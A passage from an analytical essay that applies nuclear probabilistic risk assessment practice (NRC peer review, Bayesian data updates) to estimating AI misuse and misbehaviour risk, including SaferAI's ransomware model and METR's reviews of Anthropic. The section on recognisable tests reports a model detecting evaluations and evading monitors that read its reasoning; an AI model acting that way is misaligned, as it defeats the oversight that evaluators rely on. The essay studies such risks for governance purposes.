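Peer reviewers work for plant owners, equipment suppliers and consulting firms, so critics can reasonably say the industry is checking itself. The owner of the PRA approves the team, comments on its draft report and generally treats the final report as proprietary. Under the draft guidance, a reviewer who disagrees with the rest of the team can record a dissent, but should do so only in the most exceptional cases because it is "a highly undesirable situation" for the owner. The dissent would not count as a finding. NRC staff replied that a team without consensus should record some type of finding.

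Other comments in the margins support the critics. One says that the few times someone questioned a reviewer's qualifications, the reviewer's résumé was rewritten afterwards. Another says that "Licensee's don't even fix the problem F&Os". A third, on a passage expressing hope that reviews would gradually become more consistent, suggests that after almost 20 years the industry was "perhaps doing something fundamentally wrong". These are individual staff members' views on a draft, and the agency endorsed a later revision. But NRC has acknowledged elsewhere that questions about reviewers' qualifications occasionally came up after reviews were complete.

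Several facts support the system. Nobody may review their own work, few people outside the industry have built a reactor PRA, and the NRC can audit the model or observe a closure team. Owners also have to tell the NRC about relevant findings and give it the reviewers' opinion of key assumptions. Reviewers sometimes write findings that owners dislike, as the protests over calendar-year frequencies show.

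I think these defences protect fairly well against favouritism toward a particular plant, but less well against habits that the whole industry shares. If most analysts collect failure data by surveying their colleagues, a reviewer who does the same at their own plant may not see a problem. NRC staff avoid this when they compare the notebook with a separate database, but they do so at few plants.

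The missing generator failures are weaker evidence against peer review than they might seem. Zoulis reports that the eight plants were meeting the standard overall. The teams also concentrated on changes to the plants to avoid repeating the peer reviewers' work. A routine data update after the last peer review could have left out the failures, and no outsider has to check such updates.

### Maintenance and upgrades

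NRC divides changes to a PRA into upgrades, which need a new peer review, and maintenance, which does not. A change is an upgrade if analysts use a method that is new to that PRA, apply a familiar method in a different context, or bring in requirements that earlier reviewers had no reason to assess. Moving an SR to a different Capability Category can also count. Everything else is maintenance. For data analysis, the definitions work out roughly as follows:

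| Change | Class | Peer review |
|---|---|---|
| Add recent failures and demands, using the same Bayesian method | Maintenance | None |
| Replace the industry averages with a newer edition, used in the same way | Maintenance | None |
| Start updating estimates that were previously generic | Upgrade | Review of the change |
| Switch to another accepted common-cause model | Upgrade | Review of the change |
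| Use a method that is new to reactor PRAs | Upgrade | Review of the method and of its use at the plant |

A routine data update is therefore maintenance. NRC reasons that reviewers have already approved the method and the owner has shown it can apply that method. This makes sense for the arithmetic, which hardly changes between updates, but is less convincing for the failure counts. Each new log contains new ambiguous entries, and the analysts who classify them may have changed. A plant could go through several updates without any outsider seeing how its analysts counted failures.

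Peer reviewers also examine the owner's procedure for keeping the PRA current, which is the only regular safeguard. Zoulis found that the procedures at all eight plants met the intent of the standard, but that some steps depended heavily on individual engineers. The NRC working group recommended that future inspections independently verify how owners collect new information and maintain their models, which would close part of the gap.

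### Methods without a track record

A newly developed method is one created separately from current practice or by fundamentally changing an existing method. The 2009 standard did not define such methods or set requirements for them. Gilbertson and colleagues say this gap slowed the NRC's reviews of fire protection requests and reduced the staff's confidence in peer review where new methods were involved.

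The gap was most serious for plants allowed to calculate for themselves how long equipment may stay out of service. Their owners can use the PRA repeatedly without asking the NRC each time, so a flawed method could affect many decisions. As a stopgap, the staff added a licence condition requiring these owners to get NRC approval before switching to a method outside the approved limits.

Since 2020, new methods have had their own 6 high-level and 21 supporting requirements, written by an owners' group. A team first reviews the method itself, and reviewers then check how a particular plant has used it. The method review goes beyond sampling, and Anderson's draft requires more than one reviewer for it. The team checks, among other things, whether the data behind the method are relevant and whether its developers had good reasons for removing any data.

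An owner can normally use a PRA with open findings if the owner explains them. But NRC says that a new method with even one open finding can't be used in PRAs that support licensing requests, unless the owner submits the method for NRC's own review.

Data analysts have less freedom to invent methods than fire modellers, because DA-D1 limits them to Bayesian updating. They are more likely to need these rules for common-cause failures, where DA-D5 lets them use a model that is not on its list if they justify it.

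### When to update the data again

The NRC expects owners to monitor the plant and its operating record continuously, and to consider the combined effect of changes that are not yet in the model. According to Zoulis, most of the eight plants did this well for engineering changes. Anyone who modified the plant had to fill in a checklist, which alerted the PRA engineers if the change might affect their model. The engineers learned about maintenance, operations and events at other plants less formally, through colleagues and meetings with owners' groups.

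As a result, one plant had not evaluated whether to add "open phase" conditions to its PRA when the team visited. In these conditions, one of the three conductors that bring power to the plant is disconnected. The NRC had warned the whole industry about them in 2012. A change in the plant's own failure counts would not have prompted the evaluation.

The regulation that NRC cited in its 2020 guide requires holders of combined licences to upgrade their PRA every four years until the reactor shuts down permanently. By the time they apply to renew the licence, the PRA must cover all operating modes and all initiating events. NRC also wants them to meet the whole endorsed standard at each upgrade, so in effect they must revisit their data at least every four years.

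For other plants, EPRI gives the example of new evidence equal to 5 percent of the experience behind a prior. The effect of that evidence depends heavily on whether it includes any failures. For the circulating water pumps' failure-to-run prior, 5 percent is about 18,000 hours, or about two years with one pump running continuously.

| Prior | Change in the mean after no failures | Change after one failure |
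|---|---|---|
| α = 1.655 (circulating water pump fails to run) | −4.8% | +53% |
| α = 0.881 (circulating water pump fails to start) | −4.8% | +103% |
| α = 0.5 | −4.8% | +186% |

The asymmetry is greatest for the most skewed priors, which are common for reliable equipment. An estimate for such equipment can go years without needing an update and then nearly triple in a day.

The owner who had not updated since 2016 was partly right that new data rarely change a model much. In the two-pump reactor, one failure in 240 starts would raise the estimate from 2.0 to 3.1 failures per 1,000 starts. Leaving common causes aside, that would add about 0.75 accidents per million reactor-years, or only 1.5 percent of the total CDF. But the same failure pushed the maintenance request over the NRC's threshold, so an owner who judges an update by its effect on the total could miss its effect on a decision.

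It would make sense to recheck an estimate whenever a significant component fails, and to recheck all other estimates at a fixed interval. This takes little work because few components are significant and they seldom fail. But the maintenance staff must tell the PRA engineers about each failure, and at the plant with the missing generator failures, that reporting depended on who answered a survey.

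## How AI risk models get their parameters today

AI risk modelers need to know how often criminals attempt an attack, how likely each step is to succeed and how much an AI system helps. Almost nobody records these things, so most of the modelers' parameters come from expert judgment. Reactor analysts, by contrast, can count how often a pump started and how often it failed.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the approach developed at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. Modellers choose a scenario and multiply three terms: how often someone starts the chain of events, the probability that the whole chain succeeds, and the harm if it does. They first estimate each term for a world without AI, as a baseline, and then ask experts how much AI would change it.

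### Turning a benchmark score into a probability

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for testing AI models. Cybench, for example, has 40 hacking exercises, each labelled with the time the fastest human team needed. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) used Cybench to estimate one number, the probability that a cybercrime group will develop and deploy malware at a large company once it has tricked an employee into letting it in.

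The experts started from a 25 percent baseline that forecasters had estimated in another study. They then looked at five Cybench tasks, which had taken humans from seven minutes to five and a half hours to solve. For each task, they estimated the group's chance of success if that task were the hardest its AI model could solve. Of 20 experts invited, seven finished, and the researchers discarded answers from two who had misread the question. The estimates were 30 to 35 percent with the models of the time and 40 to 65 percent with a model that could solve the hardest tasks.

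The experts worked in two groups, which disagreed more as the tasks got harder. For the fourth task, the three remaining experts in one group answered 55, 60 and 60 percent, and the two in the other both answered 33 percent. The average is 48 percent, an estimate no expert gave. The first group thought that such a capable model would transform what a gang with limited skills could do. The second thought that tidy exercises reveal little about how a model would perform in a real attack. Better scores on the same benchmark can't settle that dispute, and Murray and colleagues conclude that the field needs tests closer to real attacks.

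### A ransomware model step by step

SaferAI's larger study, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, contains nine complete scenarios. In the one with the fullest documentation, a criminal group of about ten people attacks businesses with 75 to 250 employees. It steals their data, encrypts their files and demands a ransom. The baseline probability of each step assumes that the previous step succeeded:

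| Step | Most likely value | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Break in through a flawed web application | 60% | 25–90% |
| Run malicious code | 50% | 20–90% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% |
| Map the network | 85% | 70–95% |
| Move to other machines | 65% | 50–80% |
| Collect sensitive data | 90% | 75–95% |
| Keep control from outside | 90% | 80–100% |
| Copy the data out | 85% | 70–90% |
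| Encrypt files and disable backups | 80% | 60–90% |

Multiplying the most likely values gives a 6.4 percent chance that an attack succeeds. The baseline has ten such groups, each making 200 attempts a year, and a successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million. The expected loss is therefore about $102 million a year.

Murray and colleagues publish their reasoning for each number, so readers can see where a different choice would matter. To estimate that there were ten groups, they started with an assumed 700 ransomware "affiliates", who carry out attacks with software supplied by others, and narrowed these down by size, target and method. They also assumed that 40 percent of the affiliates both steal and encrypt data. Other sources they cite found data theft in 83 to 96 percent of cases, though some of those attacks may not have involved encryption. Using 90 percent instead of 40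 would give about 21 groups and double the expected loss.

The modellers also have a version of the component boundary problem, because the right figure depends on whether an affiliate is a group or one person. In the model, each group makes 200 attempts a year and 6.4 percent succeed, which gives about 13 successes. LockBit, a large ransomware operation, had about 190 affiliates and 2,500 victims in four years, or 3.3 victims per affiliate per year. If each affiliate is a group of ten, the model's figure is about four times too high. If each is one person, a group of ten would have 33 victims a year and the model's figure is too low. Murray and colleagues define an affiliate as a group when they count actors, but treat such figures as successes per person when they estimate attempts.

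One cybersecurity expert reviewed this baseline. To estimate the effect of AI, the team approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to make 50 estimates, one for each of ten parameters at five levels of AI capability. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between those two. After an online discussion, the experts revised their estimates.

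Two benchmarks defined the capability levels. The experts used Cybench for some parameters and BountyBench, which contains 40 real software vulnerabilities, for the rest. The best results available at the time were 55 percent on Cybench and 12.5 percent on BountyBench. Some parameters are only weakly related to the benchmark they were paired with. For instance, the experts estimated ransom payments from Cybench scores, although Murray and colleagues think payments probably have little to do with either benchmark.

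### Combining the answers

Murray and colleagues fitted a distribution to each expert's answers and ran a simulation. In each trial they picked one expert at random and drew every parameter from that expert's distributions. This keeps the parameters linked, much as two pumps are linked when they share an uncertain failure rate. If an expert is 20 percent too high on all eight parameters (the probabilities of five steps, the number of groups, the number of attempts and the damage), the errors multiply and the total is too high by a factor of 4.3. Drawing each parameter from a different expert would let such errors partly cancel, making the final range too narrow.

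The table gives the results from a second panel, which consisted of language models playing the part of experts:

| Result | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success, AI of late 2025 | 0.4% | 1.6% | 15% |
| Chance of success, AI that solves all benchmark tasks | 1.3% | 4.4% | 18% |
| Annual loss, AI of late 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
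| Annual loss, AI that solves all benchmark tasks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

With the AI of late 2025, the top of the range for annual losses is about 200 times the bottom. The most likely loss is almost identical to the $102 million baseline, but this doesn't show that AI has no effect, because the baseline is a product of most likely values and the figure in the table is the peak of a skewed distribution. The two can differ widely. For example, multiplying the simulated experts' most likely values for the individual steps would give an 11 percent chance of success, while the simulated distribution peaks at 1.6 percent. Reactor analysts avoid this problem by working with means.

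The human panel expected AI to increase losses much more than the simulated panel did, in some cases by over ten times as much. A few very high estimates raised the human average above the middle half of the distribution. Murray and colleagues advise against using any of the exact numbers for decisions yet.

### Language models in place of experts

Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine scenarios, because each expert panel takes weeks or months. For the other eight, the team gave the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 five different expert personas, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. In the scenario that the human experts and the model both estimated, the model's probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower.

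In two scenarios, the simulated experts' answers implied that AI would reduce the harm from attacks. The experts argued that current tools might mislead skilled attackers. But their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, and cutting off a long upper tail lowers the expected loss even if the best guess stays the same. Part of the apparent reduction therefore came from how the model expressed uncertainty.

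Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested simulated panels on questions with known answers. They hid one AI agent's score on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked the panel to estimate it from the other agents' scores. For the two strongest models, estimates correlated with true scores at 0.91 to 0.98, and the average error was about 5 percentage points. However, the panellists' plausible ranges contained the true value only 39 to 80 percent of the time, depending on the benchmark. On one benchmark, the largest error came when the hidden agent was better than all the others, which is the situation AI risk modellers face whenever they ask about future systems.

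Simulated panels are also easy to rerun. When one panel's estimates about ransomware differed from those of human experts, Lorenz and Fritz traced the difference to an ambiguous question, reworded it and got consistent estimates. They could also rerun a study when new evidence arrived, which is rarely practical with human experts.

### Models without a panel

Some newer estimates use the same kind of chain but no expert panel. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) chose the parameters of their cyber model themselves and call them illustrative. Starting from global cybercrime losses of $500 billion a year, they calculate that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion. The starting figure has a 90 percent range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Because the result scales in proportion to it, that uncertainty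 alone gives a range of about $14 billion to $136 billion for the added losses.

For public access, such a range may be narrow enough, because even its lowest figure for added harm is far above the $1 billion reference value that Anterola and colleagues use. The conclusion is much weaker for restricted access, under which a developer checks customers' identities and monitors their use. These measures would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5 percent of the public level, and the model's figures for how well they work are the researchers' own guesses. The model also leaves out any help that AI gives to defenders.

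In one illustration, Anterola and colleagues borrowed step probabilities from SaferAI's ransomware scenario for a different attack, the takeover of a company's network. They noted that different steps are decisive in the two attacks and left the borrowed figures out of their total. They built a similar chain of steps for biological weapons but declined to calculate the harm because the evidence was too thin.

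*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) borrows more directly from reactor practice. Assessors look systematically for hazards in an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and access to tools, and trace each hazard to a possible harm. According to Murray and colleagues, the assessors then multiply three probabilities: that the capability exists, that someone misuses it, and that the misuse causes harm. They place the results in bands that span orders of magnitude. This avoids false precision, but a threefold difference like the one that decided the pump request could fall within a single band and leave the result unchanged.

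Other researchers ask experts directly for the final probability. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, the panel gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome in 2025–2030. The study's examples of catastrophe include a million deaths and $100 billion in financial losses, so two experts could give the same probability while imagining very different events. Because the estimates aren't broken into steps, readers also can't tell which assumptions to check.

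### What could update these estimates

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends treating expert estimates as priors and updating them with new evidence, such as test results. The ransomware model doesn't quite do this. When a new AI system gets a higher benchmark score, the modeller looks up what the experts predicted for that score but doesn't revise the predictions. Testing the predictions would require counting real attacks made with AI and how many of them succeeded.

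Three kinds of record might help, and each lacks something that a pump's test record has:

| Evidence | Is there a denominator? | Is the definition of failure stable? | Can outsiders see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident and crime reports | Rarely, because failed attempts go unrecorded | No, sources count different things | Partly |
| Developers' deployment records | Possibly, since developers can count accounts and requests | Not across companies | Very little |
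| Evaluations | Yes, the number of trials | Only with a fixed test setup and computing budget | Sometimes |

Incident reports mostly describe successful attacks that someone noticed. Victims may stay silent to protect their reputation, and attackers seldom publish their failures. Anterola and colleagues note that Americans filed 859,532 complaints with the FBI in 2024, reporting $16.6 billion in losses. Those losses are about 3 percent of the estimated global total, and the figures don't show how many attacks failed or how many used AI.

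The meaning of an "attempt" also varies. Murray and colleagues found a report of 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022. That is about 160,000 for each of roughly 3,000 attackers, whereas their own model uses 20 per person. The report may include every scan or phishing email, while the model includes only attempts to exploit a flaw the attacker has found. Dividing the same number of successes by each count would give success rates that differ by a factor of about 8,000.

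Developers may have better data, since they could count how many users try to misuse a model, how often safeguards stop them, and how often banned users return. Anterola and colleagues needed such figures for identity checks, monitoring and stolen accounts, but found that they are scattered and some may not be public. Security companies also hold useful records. Google researchers studied AI in cyberattacks using more than 12,000 incidents, drawing on data from the company's threat intelligence teams.

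Evaluations have the clearest denominators. In one test, an AI agent tries to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Claude Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts in an earlier evaluation and six of ten in a later one. With so few attempts, chance alone could explain the difference. The 95 percent confidence interval is 7 to 65 percent for the earlier result and 26 to 88 percent for the later.

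A run of failures is equally hard to interpret. Anterola and colleagues list an older model that failed all ten attempts as having a success probability below 5 percent, but a model with a 20 percent chance of success on each attempt would fail all ten about one time in nine. They propose stricter safeguards once the lower confidence limit for the success rate is above zero, so that one lucky success doesn't trigger them. With the statistical method they name, however, a single success in ten attempts puts that limit at 0.25 percent, which would trigger the safeguards.

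Agents complete more of the attack when a larger computing budget lets them generate more text, and researchers have seen no sign of the gains levelling off. A model that never succeeds within the test's budget might therefore succeed with a larger one. The simulated network also gives every agent the same way in, so the test can't measure how often criminals would get into a real company.

Benchmarks can also become too easy. Top models scored about 93 percent on Cybench by July 2026, and Anterola and colleagues rejected it for that reason. SaferAI had published its ransomware model seven months earlier. For the model's parameters that depend on Cybench, the experts' estimates for an AI that solves every task now describe current systems, and the experts gave no estimates for more capable AI.

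### Tests that a model can recognise

Unlike a pump, an AI model might perform differently because it is being tested. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes OpenAI's report on its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra. According to that report, the model showed more signs of detecting that it was being evaluated, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

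If a model recognises that it is being tested, there is less reason to assume that the results carry over to ordinary use, although recognition doesn't prove that the model behaves differently. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests and sees no harmful action. If the tests are representative of ordinary use, the developer can be 95 percent confident that the true rate of harmful action is below about 0.3 percent. If the model recognises the tests, that limit applies only to situations that look like tests. Another 10,000 tests of the same kind, with the same outcome, would lower the limit but make it no more relevant to ordinary use.

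### What current rules ask for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers of the most advanced models to do both risk modelling and risk estimation. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report that the code calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and that experts don't agree on what those methods are. A developer could therefore defend a nine-person panel, a simulated panel or a set of broad bands as state of the art.

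California's SB 53 covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. According to Anterola and colleagues, the law penalises a developer for failing to follow its own safety framework, but not for missing a standard shared with other companies. In the 2024 Seoul commitments, companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable.

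Most thresholds that companies have published describe what a model can do. OpenAI's "High" level for cyber risk, for example, covers a model that can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's threshold is closer to a risk estimate because it refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", but it contains no number. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold when Anterola and colleagues compared the three companies in July 2026. For chemical and biological weapons, its April 2026 policy calls for a convincing argument that the risk has not risen significantly, but doesn't specify in advance which test results would count.

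Outside review is patchy. Companies often rely on private tests, which makes it hard for anyone else to verify that a model is below a threshold. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview independently, and outsiders can repeat that kind of evaluation. But they can't assess how well a company's identity checks and monitoring work unless the company gives them access. Anterola and colleagues found no body with the power to demand such access in order to enforce a common threshold.

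None of the rules described in either paper specifies when a developer must update an elicited estimate, and Jackson and colleagues list updating risk models among the field's open problems. The closest equivalent is a testing schedule. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in 2025 that nine of twelve company safety policies set requirements for how often to run evaluations. A company could follow such a schedule and record a higher score each time, but still convert the scores into risk using the same expert answers it collected years earlier.

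## Rules that could govern AI risk parameters

Most of the data requirements in the ASME/ANS standard are about how to use evidence and aren't specific to reactors. Someone who estimates how often an AI agent deletes the wrong files has to decide what counts as the agent, which earlier agents are similar enough to supply a prior, and what to do if the new agent's record doesn't fit that prior. Reactor analysts have written rules for all of the equivalent decisions, and AI developers could adapt them.

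Researchers have already proposed some of what such rules would need. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, call for independent evaluation and for institutions that can maintain and update risk models. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities that all change when analysts add new evidence about one of them. The nuclear standard would add the conditions that require a developer to update.

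### Seven candidate rules

In this table, "analogy" marks a rule that comes from reactor practice and not from a published proposal for AI.

| Candidate rule for AI | Nuclear counterpart | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Define each parameter for a stated model version, set of tools, safeguards and group of users | DA-A | Partly proposed: Jackson and colleagues want to assess whole systems, not bare models |
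| Require evidence from the system itself for parameters above an importance threshold | DA-D1 | Analogy |
| Write down the prior and the reason for choosing it | DA-E2 | Partly proposed: *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* includes documented assumptions |
| Update the prior, after checking that the new data fit it | DA-D1 and DA-D4 | Updating is a published proposal, the check is an analogy |
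| Limit the use of old data after a model changes | DA-D8 | Analogy |
| Accept expert judgment only with a written rationale | DA-D2 | Analogy, though Murray and colleagues already publish their reasoning |
| Have independent reviewers record findings that the developer must resolve | Peer review | Independent evaluation is a published proposal, binding findings are an analogy |

The boundary of an AI parameter has to include more than the model. Jackson and colleagues include the tools, the interface and the "scaffolding", the software that lets a model work through a long task. The boundary also has to account for users, because a developer may apply different safeguards to different groups. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one example. Suppose a filter misses 1 percent of dangerous requests, but 2 percent of all requests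 bypass it. If dangerous requests are equally common among filtered and unfiltered requests, about 3 percent of them get through. A developer who measured only the filtered requests would underestimate that rate by a factor of about three, however many requests it tested.

A written rationale helps readers see whether a risk rating changed because of new evidence or added caution. According to The Next Web, Anthropic raised one of its risk ratings to reflect uncertainty but said its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". Under NRC policy, analysts would leave that caution out of the estimate, and decision-makers would apply it when making decisions. A developer that prefers to include caution in the rating should at least record how much it added. Otherwise, the next analyst may use the rating as a prior and mistake the caution for evidence.

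### Which parameters need their own evidence

The two importance measures for reactors work badly in a model with a single chain, because neither singles out particular steps. In SaferAI's ransomware scenario, every successful attack passes through all nine steps, so each step has a Fussell-Vesely importance of 1 and would count as significant. The risk achievement worth of a step is 1 divided by its probability, which is 2.0 for running malicious code and less for every other step, so no step exceeds the threshold of 2.

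A more useful test for a chain is how far the result moves when a parameter goes from the bottom of its plausible range to the top. For the baseline of the ransomware scenario, the factors are:

| Step | 5th to 95th percentile | Change in the result |
|---|---|---|
| Run malicious code | 20–90% | 4.5 times |
| Break in through a flawed web application | 25–90% | 3.6 times |
| Gain administrator rights | 25–90% | 3.6 times |
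| Each of the other six steps | | 1.6 times or less |

With a threshold of 2, the modellers would need direct evidence for three steps and could leave the other six to expert judgment. Murray and colleagues already calculate how much each factor contributes to the increase in harm and to the uncertainty, so applying the threshold would take them little extra work.

The test relies on the experts' own ranges, so an overconfident expert who gives a narrow range can exempt a parameter from the check that would expose the error. Reactor screening has a similar flaw. Lorenz and Fritz found this kind of overconfidence in their simulated panels, whose ranges often missed the true value. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* has a related weakness, because its method allows analysts to weight an expert's estimate by the expert's own confidence in it. To catch such errors, analysts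 would also have to check some parameters below the threshold.

Risk achievement worth is still a good measure for safeguards. If every harmful action has to get past a monitor that misses 2 percent of them, the monitor has a risk achievement worth of 50, meaning the risk would be 50 times higher without it. The developer should therefore measure the monitor's miss rate on the current system.

### An illustration with a coding agent

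The numbers in this example are invented. A developer wants to know how often its coding agent takes a harmful action, such as deleting data without permission. The parameter is this rate for one version of the agent, with a fixed set of tools, its safeguards switched on, and business customers as users.

Earlier versions supply a gamma prior with α = 0.5 and β = 5,000 tasks, so the mean is 1 harmful action per 10,000 tasks. The developer then runs the new version on 10,000 tasks and finds three harmful actions. The posterior mean is:

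(0.5 + 3) / (5,000 + 10,000) = 2.3 × 10⁻⁴, or 2.3 per 10,000 tasks

Before relying on that figure, the developer calculates how often agents described by the prior would do at least this badly:

- P(0) = (5,000/15,000)^0.5 = 0.577
- P(1) = 0.577 × 0.5 × 2/3 = 0.192
- P(2) = 0.192 × 1.5/2 × 2/3 = 0.096
- P(3 or more) = 1 − 0.866 = 0.13

That is above the usual limit of 0.05, so the update is defensible. The estimate is still rough, with a 90 percent range from about 0.7 to 4.7 per 10,000. At a million tasks a day, an increase from 1 to 2.3 per 10,000 means about 230 harmful actions a day instead of 100.

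Now suppose the new version had taken 20 harmful actions. The tail probability is about 0.00006, so only one agent in 16,000 would do this badly if the prior were right. The developer should find out why the count is so high before using the prior. The new version may have a tool that gives it more opportunities to do damage, or the people grading the tasks may have become stricter.

The developer also has to decide how far records from earlier versions still apply. One option is to halve the prior's weight, to α = 0.25 and β = 2,500. This keeps the mean at 1 per 10,000 but gives the new record more influence:

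| Harmful actions in 10,000 tasks | Estimate with the full prior | Estimate with half the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 13.7 | 16.2 |

*Estimates are harmful actions per 10,000 tasks.*

With 20 harmful actions, both estimates are well below the observed rate. Halving the prior's weight doesn't remove the conflict, since the tail probability rises only to about 0.001. With no harmful actions, the weaker prior gives the lower estimate, so discounting old data doesn't always make the estimate more cautious.

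There is no mathematical reason to prefer one half to one third or one tenth. The developer could run both versions on the same tasks to see how similar they are. It should fix the discount before looking at the new version's record. Gentillon and colleagues objected to analysts who tuned a prior until they liked the posterior, and a developer under commercial pressure has more reason to tune a prior this way than a pump owner does.

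Passing the check is only weak evidence that the prior fits the agent. The developer would reject the full prior only after five or more harmful actions, and an agent that took harmful actions at three times the prior's mean rate would have an 18 percent chance of taking that many.

The result can also depend on how the developer counts harmful actions. Suppose 17 of the 20 came from one flaw, which appears whenever a folder has a certain name. Reactor analysts count repeated failures from a single recurring problem as one. Under that rule the count would fall to four, the tail probability would be 0.08, and the prior would pass. But nobody has repaired this flaw, and every customer with such a folder will encounter it. The developer needs to find out how common those folders are in real use, because counting all 17 is right only if the tests contain such folders about as often as customers'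 systems do.

### How far the comparison with pumps holds

A plant may keep the same pump for decades, while a developer can replace a model within months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. But AI developers can collect data much faster than plants can. A pump tested once a month would need more than 800 years to reach 10,000 starts, while a developer may be able to run 10,000 tasks in days. The speed at which models change is a reason for a rule to require updates with each version instead of every few years. The rule should count time from the first day of internal use, because staff may use a model long before customers can.

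Misuse is harder to fit into the framework than pump failures are, because attackers look for weak points. If each attempt to defeat a safeguard had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of success, someone who tried 1,000 times would have about a 10 percent chance of succeeding at least once. But a real attacker learns from each attempt. Once someone finds a wording that works, they can reuse and share it, and the success rate for that attack may go from almost zero to almost one overnight. Jackson and colleagues similarly criticize existing cyber risk frameworks for assuming human attackers whose characteristics stay fairly stable.

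Bayesian updating with a constant failure rate can't solve that problem, but it can still help with other misuse parameters, such as the share of banned users who return. A better measure for the safeguard itself might be how many hours skilled testers need to find a way around it. The old estimate would expire as soon as someone published a successful method.

A model may also behave differently in tests and in ordinary use. Reactor analysts have a milder version of this problem when the conditions behind generic data differ from those at their plant. An AI developer could compare test results, treated as the generic evidence, with monitored use, treated as the system's own record. Suppose an agent took one harmful action in 10,000 test tasks, and monitoring found eight in 10,000 real ones. After updating a Jeffreys prior with the test result, the developer would find that the probability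 of eight or more harmful actions in the real tasks was only about 0.01, so the tests are a poor guide to use. But if a model evades its monitors, the record of real use would also undercount harmful actions. The developer would then need another source, such as customer complaints or system logs, just as NRC staff compare a plant's notebook with a separate database.

The lack of any record of AI-caused catastrophes doesn't by itself rule out a PRA, since reactor analysts built their estimates from component failures. Jackson and colleagues identify a deeper difference, which is that classical PRA assumes analysts can identify most ways of failing in advance, whereas a language model works in open-ended settings, reaches its decisions opaquely and can fail in ways that hide the error.

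Rules about parameters don't help analysts find missing scenarios in AI or reactor models, as shown by the plant whose model omitted a generator controller. The danger is greater for AI because analysts know less about which scenarios they have missed, and well-documented parameters could make an incomplete model look more reliable than it is.

Few people are both independent of AI companies and able to review their systems. Nuclear peer reviewers also come from the industry they review, so complete independence can't be a precondition. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out minimum conditions for evaluators, including expertise in how evaluations can go wrong and no equity in the company. Review by a company's own model is harder to defend. The Next Web reports that Anthropic gave an instance of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal documents and asked whether a draft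 risk report omitted or misrepresented anything. Claude took 24 minutes and began by pointing out its own conflict of interest. Such a check may catch errors quickly, but it would not satisfy the NRC's rule that nobody reviews their own work, since the reviewer and the subject of the report come from the same company and model family.

### What METR could check at Anthropic

METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic are a useful test of the last candidate rule. In May, METR (2026) examined the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey, and METR criticised its sample size, question wording and use as evidence of overall risk. Nuclear peer reviewers would have recorded this as a finding about poorly supported expert judgment, and the owner would have had to address it.

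METR's access varied from one review to the next. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. Reviewers with this kind of access can check whether an argument follows from the evidence in the document, but not whether the document leaves something out.

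METR had far more access when it assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included about 15 interviews. That is roughly 28 person-weeks, compared with 10 to 16 for a full nuclear peer review. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

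With that access, METR could test a public statement against private evidence. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic told the public in August that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

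The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but the public wording put Anthropic on the safe side of 2 and left out how close it was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But it also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which a reader could not have judged from the public report alone.

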